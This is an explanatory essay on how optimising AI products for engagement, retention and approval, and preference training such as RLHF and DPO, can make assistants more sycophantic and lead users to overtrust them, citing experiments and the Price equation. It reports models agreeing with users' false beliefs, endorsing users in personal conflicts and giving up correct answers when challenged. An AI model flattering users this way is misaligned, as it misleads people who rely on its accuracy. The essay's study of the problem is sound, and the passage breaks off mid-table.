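# Proxy objectives in AI products: how optimising for engagement, retention and satisfaction can lead users to trust too much

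## Product measures, calibrated trust and unintended harm

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an organisation tries to raise because it cannot easily measure what it wants. Companies that make AI assistants rely on proxies such as how long people use the assistant, whether they come back and whether they press the thumbs-up button. Some researchers worry that these proxies favour assistants that people trust more than the assistants' accuracy warrants, and that this can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

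Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant, one plain-spoken and one that praises its users' ideas and rarely contradicts them. More people return to the flattering version and rate its answers highly, so the company releases it to everyone. Users then check its answers less and catch fewer errors.

The case is invented, but experiments lend some support to each half of it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three assistants: one neutral, one challenging and one sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) examined how sycophancy affects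 people's work by having 24 students repair faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot, the students spent more time following unhelpful advice and got significantly worse results. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and the students rated the two equally helpful and reliable. The sycophantic chatbot would therefore not have won a test based on those ratings, although a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest preference.

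### How a company builds and changes a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Engineers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers to prompts and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scores for ChatGPT cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer.

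Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using scores derived from human judgements. Raters compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. They cannot read every answer the model produces in training, so engineers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the scores.

A company can change a product a great deal without more training by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's first message. This takes almost no effort. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model with different system prompts and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers. The model's final answer was correct 81.9% of the time with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% with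 instructions to agree and validate. On ordinary knowledge questions without pushback, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%, so a standard exam would have shown almost no difference between them.

The interface is everything around the answers, including buttons, memory of past conversations and notifications. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes one interface change, a pop-up reminder to take a break during long sessions.

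Companies run A/B tests to decide whether a change is an improvement. They randomly assign users to the old version or the new one, keep each user on the same version across visits, and compare the two groups on a chosen measure. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. There is good reason to defer to these tests over designers' opinions. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it often has to choose between versions.

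### Engagement, retention and satisfaction

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes or sessions. It serves as a proxy for how useful the product is in daily life. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010) gives an example from Google. The Gmail team reasoned that committed users check their email routinely, so it tracked the percentage of active users who visited on five or more days in a week.

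Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period, for instance the share of one week's users who are still active three months later. It stands for lasting value. OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get done what they came to do, and that it also tracks daily, weekly and monthly return visits, because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". (Business reports use the same word for something else. The "net revenue retention" of about 900% in the prospectus of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year ago, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. It does not count returning users.)

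A satisfaction signal is a user's immediate approval of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a preference between two answers. How well it reflects the answer's quality depends on what users can judge on the spot. When Naveed and Fain had people discuss policy questions with their differently prompted assistants, satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the version without special instructions. Trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26 respectively. Accuracy and ratings came from separate tasks, so the result does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may have lost points for its tone, and the openly sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the version without special instructions.

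Companies have sound reasons for using these measures. Servers already log visits and messages, and *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar et al., 2026) notes that preference labels are cheap to collect and easy to optimise. A company can also compare return visits after a few weeks, whereas the effects of bad advice about a career or a symptom may take years to appear, and the company may never hear of them. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), describes a cycle in which wider adoption drives revenue and revenue pays for more computing power. It adds that use becomes more predictable as it turns from novelty into habit, which strengthens the business.

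These measures are still hard to interpret. Rodden and colleagues point out that page views for a feature may rise because people like it or because the layout has confused them. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave one test group very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Using a proxy to choose between versions of a product can make it a less reliable guide to the real goal, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

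Their remedy was to judge experiments mainly by sessions per user, reasoning that "satisfied users will come more". That works when users can see the fault, as with useless search results, which may lead them to try a competitor. But a user who trusts a fluent, agreeable answer may be satisfied with it even when it is wrong.

### Calibrated trust and over-reliance

The standard vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the machine. A person can trust a machine without relying on it, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on.

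Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See's examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. They also distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a system about as much where it is weak as where it is strong.

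An example shows why both matter. An assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, 94 in all. Under-reliance is rejecting right answers, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Over-reliance is accepting wrong ones, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions, with over-reliance as failing to detect errors in faulty output and under-reliance as needlessly doubting or correcting output that has none. The table compares this user with three others who see the same 100 answers.

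| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User in the example | 76 | 18 | 94 | 5% | 90% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Judges every answer correctly | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts four in five, regardless of quality | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 80% |

The last two users both accept 80 answers, the same number the assistant gets right, but one catches every error and the other lets 16 through. Total acceptance therefore doesn't measure how well users catch errors. It is also a poor measure of progress. If a redesign led the user in the example to accept everything, acceptance would rise by six answers: four correct answers the user used to reject and two errors the user used to catch. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors cause,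 which total acceptance doesn't measure.

Average accuracy can hide the harm done when people trust a wrong answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI help. Some kinds raised accuracy most when the assistant was right but lowered it most when the assistant was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. Showing people only the evidence that the assistant had found, alongside search results, worked better. Accuracy on claims that the assistant judged correctly was 79.3%, compared with 61.5% at baseline, and the evidence did not lower accuracy on the other claims.

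### What a return visit reveals about trust

People sometimes pull back from a tool that performs badly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid money to use an AI tool. Bids averaged $0.27 when the tool had made one error, $0.24 when it had made three and $0.21 when it had made five. If use responds to errors this way, rising use can be a sign of a better product.

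Whether people trust an unreliable assistant depends largely on whether they find out about its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser that was either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and Jones, Wong and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. The questions were hard. Each had two options, and people in a preliminary study got only 47% of them right. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against,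 which is often true of people who ask an assistant for help.

Return visits rise when an assistant becomes more accurate and users notice. They can also rise when it becomes more agreeable and users do not notice that its accuracy has not improved. If both changes are equally likely to cause a given rise, the rise is no evidence of which one happened. A rise is stronger evidence of better accuracy in programming, where bad code often fails to run, than in marriage advice, where nobody tells the user the correct answer afterwards.

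### Harm without an attacker or a malfunction

Misplaced trust in a film recommendation wastes an evening, but it becomes a safety problem when the answer is a drug dose or a legal deadline, because the user's own judgement is often the last check before an error does damage. Jones and colleagues point out that an unreliable system is harmful only to the extent that people accept its answers or follow its recommendations.

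A product can become more dangerous even if its error rate doesn't change. Suppose a plain assistant and a flattering one each make 20 errors in 100 answers, so both score 80% on an accuracy test. Users of the plain assistant catch half of the errors and act on the other 10, while users of the flattering one act on 18. Even a more accurate assistant can do more harm than the one it replaces. If the flattering assistant made only 15 errors and users still acted on 90% of them, they would act on 13 or 14, compared with 10 for the plain assistant.

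In this example, nobody has attacked the system and no part of it has broken, unlike on the Royal Majesty, where the navigation failed. Safety checks tend to focus on other kinds of problem. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the safety evaluations that could block a launch were mostly about direct harms by a malicious user. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap for emotional harms, which it attributes to "systems performing as designed". These harms build up over weeks or months, so a reviewer who inspects single answers finds nothing wrong. The paper is about people's emotional lives rather than the accuracy of their beliefs, but habits of checking can erode in the same gradual way.

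People often say that such harm arises without malicious intent, which can mean that nobody aimed at the harm, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody is to blame for it. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A drug company may foresee a side effect that it does not want, and a builder who never considered the load on a wall may be at fault when it falls. In its account of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that the effects "were not intended", but also that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in that model for a while, and that interpreting user feedback correctly was the company's own responsibility. OpenAI therefore denied aiming at the effects, admitted some general foresight and accepted responsibility. Explaining the harm by proxies requires only that nobody aimed at it. Whether anyone foresaw it or is to blame depends on what particular people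 knew and did.

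## How selecting on one measure changes traits nobody measured

When a company keeps the versions that score best, or a training algorithm favours the answers that score best, any trait that tends to accompany a high score also becomes more common. This happens even if the trait isn't part of the score and nobody recorded it or meant to select for it. The average of a trait changes by its covariance with the weight that selection gives each candidate. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.)

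### The Price equation

Biologists have had the general form of this result since about 1970, when George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, derived it to describe natural selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, shows that it needs no biology, only bookkeeping about two collections of things, one before selection and one after. A candidate's weight, w, is its share of the collection afterwards divided by its share before, so a candidate that doubles its share has a weight of 2. Shares add up to 1 both times, so the weights average 1. Write z for a candidate's value on some trait, and Δz for any change in that value between the two collections. Then:

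change in average z = cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

The proof starts from the new average, which is the average of w × (z + Δz) over the old shares. Subtracting the old average of z leaves two terms. The first is the average of w × z minus the average of z, which equals the covariance of w and z because w averages 1. The second is the average of w × Δz. Gardner calls the first the selection term and the second the transmission term.

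Suppose half of a company's users have a plain assistant with a flattery score of 2 and half have a warmer one with a score of 4, so the average is 3. After a test, the company moves users across until three quarters have the warmer assistant. Dividing each assistant's new share of users by its old share gives weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance between weight and flattery is 0.5, so average flattery rises to 3.5. If engineers also lower both assistants' flattery scores by one point, the transmission term is −1 and the average ends at 2.5, below where it started.

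Price also showed that the selection term equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating weight to the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance among the candidates. This holds even when the true relationship is curved. Selection therefore can't change a trait if the line is flat or if all candidates are alike in that trait, however much users would have liked more of it.

Some critics find the equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replied that a child who doesn't know the rules would find that statement very informative. The equation is an identity, so it can't predict whether flattery will rise in a particular product. But it shows an investigator what to measure, which is how flattery and survival vary together across the candidates.

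*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends the same bookkeeping to the algorithms that train neural networks. With several traits, the selection term becomes a table of the traits' variances and covariances, multiplied by each trait's direct effect on the weight. A trait with no direct effect can therefore change if it covaries with one that has. Suppose users return to a warm assistant and don't care whether it agrees with them. Let warmth and agreement each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, and let each unit of warmth add 0.5 to the weight. Selection then raises warmth by 0.5 and agreement by 0.3.

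### Training on a reward as a form of selection

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove results of the same form for language models. They start with a prompt that conveys a false belief and the answers the model might give before training on human preferences. Each answer has an original probability and a reward, r, from the reward model. The training objective is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities, and a number β sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the penalty. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so at β = 0 nothing changes.

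Their Theorem 1 concerns any trait g of an answer, such as whether it agrees with the user. (The trait must not take infinitely large values.) With Z as the average of e^(βr) under the original probabilities, the theorem reads:

average g after training − average g before = cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

If w = e^(βr)/Z, then w averages 1 and the right-hand side is cov(w, g), the selection term of the Price equation. There is no transmission term because this idealised training changes how often the model gives each answer but does not change the answers themselves.

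Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's false belief, the rest correct it, and each agreeing answer earns 1 more point of reward than each correcting one. At β = 1, training multiplies the probability of agreeing answers by 2.72 relative to correcting ones. Their weight rises from 0.20 to 0.54 while the weight of correcting answers stays at 0.80, so agreeing answers become about 40% of the total. At β = 2, the multiplier is 7.39 and the share is about 65%. Nobody has told the model to agree, and the shares are the same even if the reward model gave the extra point for a friendlier tone or a more confident style, as it may have.

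When a trait is either present or absent, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that have it at the start. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost nothing to amplify in a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. That protection weakens under strong selection pressure. With the same one-point advantage, an agreement rate of 1% grows to about 7% at β = 2. This is a rise of only about six percentage points, but it means about seven times as many wrong confirmations.

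Theorem 2 gives a simpler formula for gentle pressure. When β is small, the shift is approximately β times the covariance between the trait and the reward itself, so agreement grows if agreeing answers receive a higher reward on average than correcting ones. In the example, the covariance is 0.16, so at β = 0.1 the approximation gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points, close to the exact figure of about 1.65. At β = 2, it gives 32 points, but the true rise is about 45.

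Stronger optimisation can even reverse the direction of the change, because e^(βr) gives enormous weight to the few highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove this by constructing a case, and a simple example illustrates it. Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user, and all of them earn a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, 95% earn 0 and the best 5% earn 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 1 its share rises from 20% to about 26%. At β = 2 the best corrections dominate, and the share of agreement falls to about 8%. If a few flattering answers had the highest rewards instead, strong optimisation would favour agreement. Measurements taken under mild optimisation therefore don't reliably predict the effects of heavy optimisation.

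Theorem 3 covers best-of-N, where the system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer is kept if the other N − 1 all score lower. U is the answer's rank by reward, from 0 for the worst answer the model might give to 1 for the best. The chance that one random answer scores lower is U, and the chance that all the others do is U^(N−1). The shift in any trait g is N × cov(g, U^(N−1)). This is again a covariance with a weight, N × U^(N−1), which averages 1 if no two answers tie. With 16 candidates, the weight is about 7.4 for an answer at the 95th percentile and about 0.0005 for one at the median. This formula is exact for best-of-N, whereas Theorem 1 describes an ideal that practical training only approximates.

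### From raters' comparisons to a reward gap

The theorems take the reward as given, but a reward model learns its scores from people's comparisons. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make it score agreement itself more highly. The usual method converts a win rate into a difference in score by taking the log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of agreement beating correction, averaged over such pairs, are positive. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the method's mathematical form. If their choices fit it badly, the difference in average reward can have the wrong sign.

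Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that penalises it. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are about +0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.6 for the absurd ones, so the weighted average is slightly negative and the reward model penalises agreement.

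### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using questions with known answers. Each prompt contained a user's mistake or a user's challenge to a correct reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt, 64 with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct the user. They scored the answers with three publicly available reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and compared the two groups' average scores.

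Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's earlier answer.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may also have produced more encouraging or more assertive prose, and that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the measured preference may therefore be for that style. This matters more for repairing the reward model than for predicting what happens to users, because selecting for a pleasing style also selects for agreement if the two occur together. A more serious limit is that companies often train with larger, private reward models, so the 30% to 40% shouldn't be read as an estimate for any commercial assistant.

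In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the tilt predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts into those where the reward leaned towards agreement and those where it leaned towards correction. They then had a different model answer each prompt N times and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the first group of prompts, but less sycophantic and more truthful on the second.

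The experiment tests more than the arithmetic of Theorem 3, because the tilt came from answers written to instructions, while the selection was among answers that another model gave without such instructions. The tilt carried over from the instructed answers to the uninstructed ones.

Optimising for human approval can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, also interprets the result as showing that the direction depends on bias in the comparison data. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the shift in each group of prompts. If agreement rises by 20 percentage points on 35 prompts out of 100 and falls by 5 points on the other 65, the average still rises by almost 4 points. Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than in the version it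 started from, but this is only one pair of models, and their training differed from the best-of-N test in more than the strength of selection.

### When the training data look neutral

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when inspection of the data finds that the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report this effect in OLMo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. One stage of its training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. To measure sycophancy, they took 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, challenged each answer in 11 ways,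 and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

The data contained almost nothing that looked like a cause of sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn, and an automatic search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. Comparing the preferred and rejected answers suggested that the data discouraged sycophancy. The preferred answers agreed with the user's position 5.9% of the time, and the rejected answers 6.4%. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer in only 10.6% of cases.

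The difference came from which models had written the answers. In about half the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The idea was that a student model can learn from the gap in quality. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained a student on this half alone, its sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

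This complicates the simple story that raters reward agreement and the model learns to agree. It still fits the covariance account, because DPO in effect rewards an answer for being more typical of the preferred teacher than of the rejected one. Backing down when challenged is much more typical of the large teacher, so it earns a high implicit reward even on prompts that never appeared in the data. The covariance that matters can therefore be nearly absent from the examples people inspect and still appear in the model's later conversations. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples did not reduce the effect, which suggests that it was spread thinly across the whole set.

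The finding comes from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a single kind of test. It also depends on how developers build the pairs. The official version of Tülu 3, another open model, was trained on pairs drawn from many models and judged for quality by a GPT-4-class model, and its sycophancy fell slightly at the same stage of training.

### Selecting among versions of a product

The same arithmetic applies when people do the choosing. Suppose a team tests 20 variants of a system prompt and keeps the one with the highest return rate. Suppose too that, across variants, the measured return rate has a correlation of 0.3 with trust inflation, meaning how far a variant raises users' trust above what its accuracy warrants. If both quantities are normally distributed, the chosen variant's return rate will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected trust inflation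 will be 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The team could easily overlook this link, because a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in trust inflation.

Each additional variant tested adds less to the expected shift in the unmeasured trait. The shift would be 0.17 standard deviations for the better of two variants and 0.75 for the best of 100. Noise in the experiment also weakens the effect, because the team is then selecting partly on chance. The correlation of 0.3 already reflects this noise, since it is with the measured score.

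Five such rounds would add 2.8 standard deviations, but only under conditions that real products may not meet. Each new batch has to start from the last winner and inherit all of its trust inflation. If the new variants inherit only half of the excess, the winners level off at about 1.1 standard deviations above the starting point. The variants also have to differ in trust inflation in every round, because selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary. The correlation has to last too. Users may tire of praise, and then more of it would stop bringing them back and might drive them away. Finally, no other part of the process, such as an accuracy test before launch, can select against the trait. The 2.8 figure is only a calculation without measurements of trust inflation across many releases.

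### When selecting for approval starts to do harm

So far trust inflation has been a side effect, and a product with a harmful side effect can still be an improvement. To find when the harm outweighs the gain in quality, suppose that users' approval of a version is Q + T, where Q is its quality and T is its trust inflation. Suppose also that its real value to them is Q − cT, where c is the harm from each unit of trust inflation. Assume that Q and T are independent and normally distributed across the candidate versions.

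The expected change in value for each unit of approval gained is the covariance of value and approval divided by the variance of approval. Because Q and T are independent, the covariance is var Q − c × var T, and the variance of approval is var Q + var T. So:

expected value per unit of approval = (var Q − c × var T) / (var Q + var T)

Selecting for approval helps when var Q exceeds c × var T. With c = 2 and var T = 1, the effect is +0.4 when var Q is 4 and −0.5 when var Q is 1. The table shows the average outcome when a company keeps the candidate with the highest approval out of 20.

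| Variance of quality among candidates | Approval | Quality | Trust inflation | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 2 | +3.2 | +2.2 | +1.1 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |

Approval and quality both rise substantially in every row. A company that tracked both would see them improve while its users became worse off.

The rows differ only in how much the candidates vary in quality. The proxy and the users are the same. Early in a product's life, some versions may be far better than others, and selecting on approval mostly favours the good ones. Once the team has fixed the obvious faults, the remaining candidates may be about equally good, and selecting on approval then mostly favours whatever else pleases people. A measure that served the company well for years can therefore become harmful without any visible change. This may not happen, because a new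 generation of models may bring back large differences in quality, or the variance of trust inflation may shrink along with the variance of quality.

The effect of selection depends as much on what users can perceive as on how much the candidates differ. Suppose the variance of quality is 4, but approval reflects only 40% of each difference in quality because users can't check most of the answers. The covariance becomes 0.4 × 4 − 2 × 1 = −0.4, so selection does harm even though the candidates differ greatly in quality. The same selection rule could therefore improve a company's coding assistant but worsen its medical advice, which users find harder to check.

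The assumption most open to doubt is that Q and T are independent. More capable models may be better at both answering questions and sounding trustworthy. With var Q = 4, var T = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the gain per unit of approval drops from 0.4 to about 0.14. If better versions tend to be less flattering, with a correlation of −0.5, the gain rises from 0.4 to 1.

### Where Goodhart's law fits

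The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The term "Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which is useful here because only some of them make users worse off.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the candidates with the highest scores tend to have large errors as well as real merit, and to be worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the approval model it corresponds to c = 0, where trust inflation misleads the company but harms nobody. The expected value per unit of approval is then var Q / (var Q + var T), which is below 1 but never negative. Approval overstates each new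 version's improvement, but the new version is still better on average. Selection does damage in this model only if the error in the score is itself something that hurts people.

That conclusion depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. With normally distributed errors, the effect is very weak. But if extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A few extremely likeable versions would be enough to make the highest ratings a bad sign, even if trust inflation did no harm itself.

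In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the product into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Some warmth may help a nervous beginner keep asking questions, so a company that had compared only mildly warm assistants with cold ones would find that warmth and learning rise together. Far more warmth might stop the beginner from hearing about mistakes. The harm per unit, c, is then small at first and large later, so the calculation above, which treats c as constant, would underestimate the harm for a product that has been through many rounds of selection.

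Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which teaches them nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to chatbots. Longer answers may score well because informative answers tend to be long. If a reward model learns to favour length, training a chatbot against it will then produce longer answers with no more information in them. Daily reminder notifications could similarly raise an assistant's return rate without making it more useful.

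Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. A product team whose bonuses depend on return visits could behave like the breeders. The calculations above don't assume such a team, so proxy selection can inflate trust even in a company where everyone is honest.

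### A good correlation is not enough

Medical statisticians often use a surrogate, a quick measure such as a blood test, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) explains the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates strongly with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. For the same reason, a company gets only weak reassurance about its proxy from finding that people who give more thumbs-up get better answers, or that people who use the product more stay longer.

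Selecting a treatment on one measure has led to deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats often associated with death from heart disease. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a more flattering version of its assistant, and users rate 1,000 answers from each version.

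| Version | Right answers | Liked | Wrong answers | Liked | Total liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 720 | 200 | 60 | 780 |
| New | 750 | 720 | 250 | 150 | 870 |

The new version gets 90 more likes than the old one but gives 50 fewer right answers. It gained the likes by making wrong answers more appealing. In both versions, liked answers are still more likely to be right than the rest. In the old version, 92% of liked answers are right, compared with 36% of the others. In the new one, the figures are 83% and 23%. An analyst who looked at only one version would correctly conclude that users prefer right answers, but might then assume that the version with more likes must also have more right answers.

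Differences between users can produce the same reversal. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes a streaming service where people with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer. A change might get loyal viewers to watch much more while slightly putting off those who were close to cancelling. For example, 800 loyal users might go from 10 sessions a week to 12, with 95% of them staying, as before. Another 200 users might go from 2 sessions to 1.5, with their retention falling from 50% to 35%. Average sessions would rise from 8.4 to 9.9, while the number of subscribers who stay would fall from 860 to 830. Heavy users would still be the most likely to stay, so the correlation between sessions and retention would look as strong as before.

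In both examples, the company has checked a correlation across answers or users within one version. Selection between versions depends on a correlation across versions, that is, whether the versions that get more approval also serve people better. A company can't find this out from ratings alone, however many it collects. It also has to measure accuracy or benefit separately for each version, over a range of versions that differ in how much people like them.

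## Why people prefer answers that they then trust too much

Selecting answers for user approval leads people to trust them too much only if some trait of the answers increases both approval and trust without making the answers more accurate. Researchers have tested several such traits, mainly agreement with the user, a warm manner, and confident or lengthy wording. The evidence is strongest for agreement, although some experiments found that people trusted an agreeable assistant less.

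Part of that conflict arises because studies measure different things. Liking is how much people enjoy an assistant, how highly they rate it and whether they would choose it again. Stated trust is what they say when asked whether it is capable or honest. Reliance is what they do with its answers. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated AI's empathy at 67.8 after five days of friendly chats, compared with 51.6 after a journaling exercise. Their trust in chatbots hardly differed, at 3.30 and 3.25. A thumbs-up records liking, so it doesn't show whether the user believed the answer or acted on it.

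### Agreement in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on agreement. The study first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, took the user's side. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models' average was about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher. Even the least agreeable model was 38 points above the human rate, according to a chart in The Decoder.

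These percentages exclude replies that took no explicit position, which made up about 70% of a typical model's replies. The 87% endorsement rate therefore applies only to the replies that did take one. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in other ways.

The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Alone, this figure is weak evidence of flattery, because a model answering at random would side with the writer about 50% of the time. The advice questions are better evidence because the human advisers approved in some cases and not in others. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe current assistants. The experiments on how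 people react to agreement should stay relevant for longer.

In two of those experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. In a third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much endorsement changed people's ratings, compared with condemnation. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

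| Rating | Imagined quarrel, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
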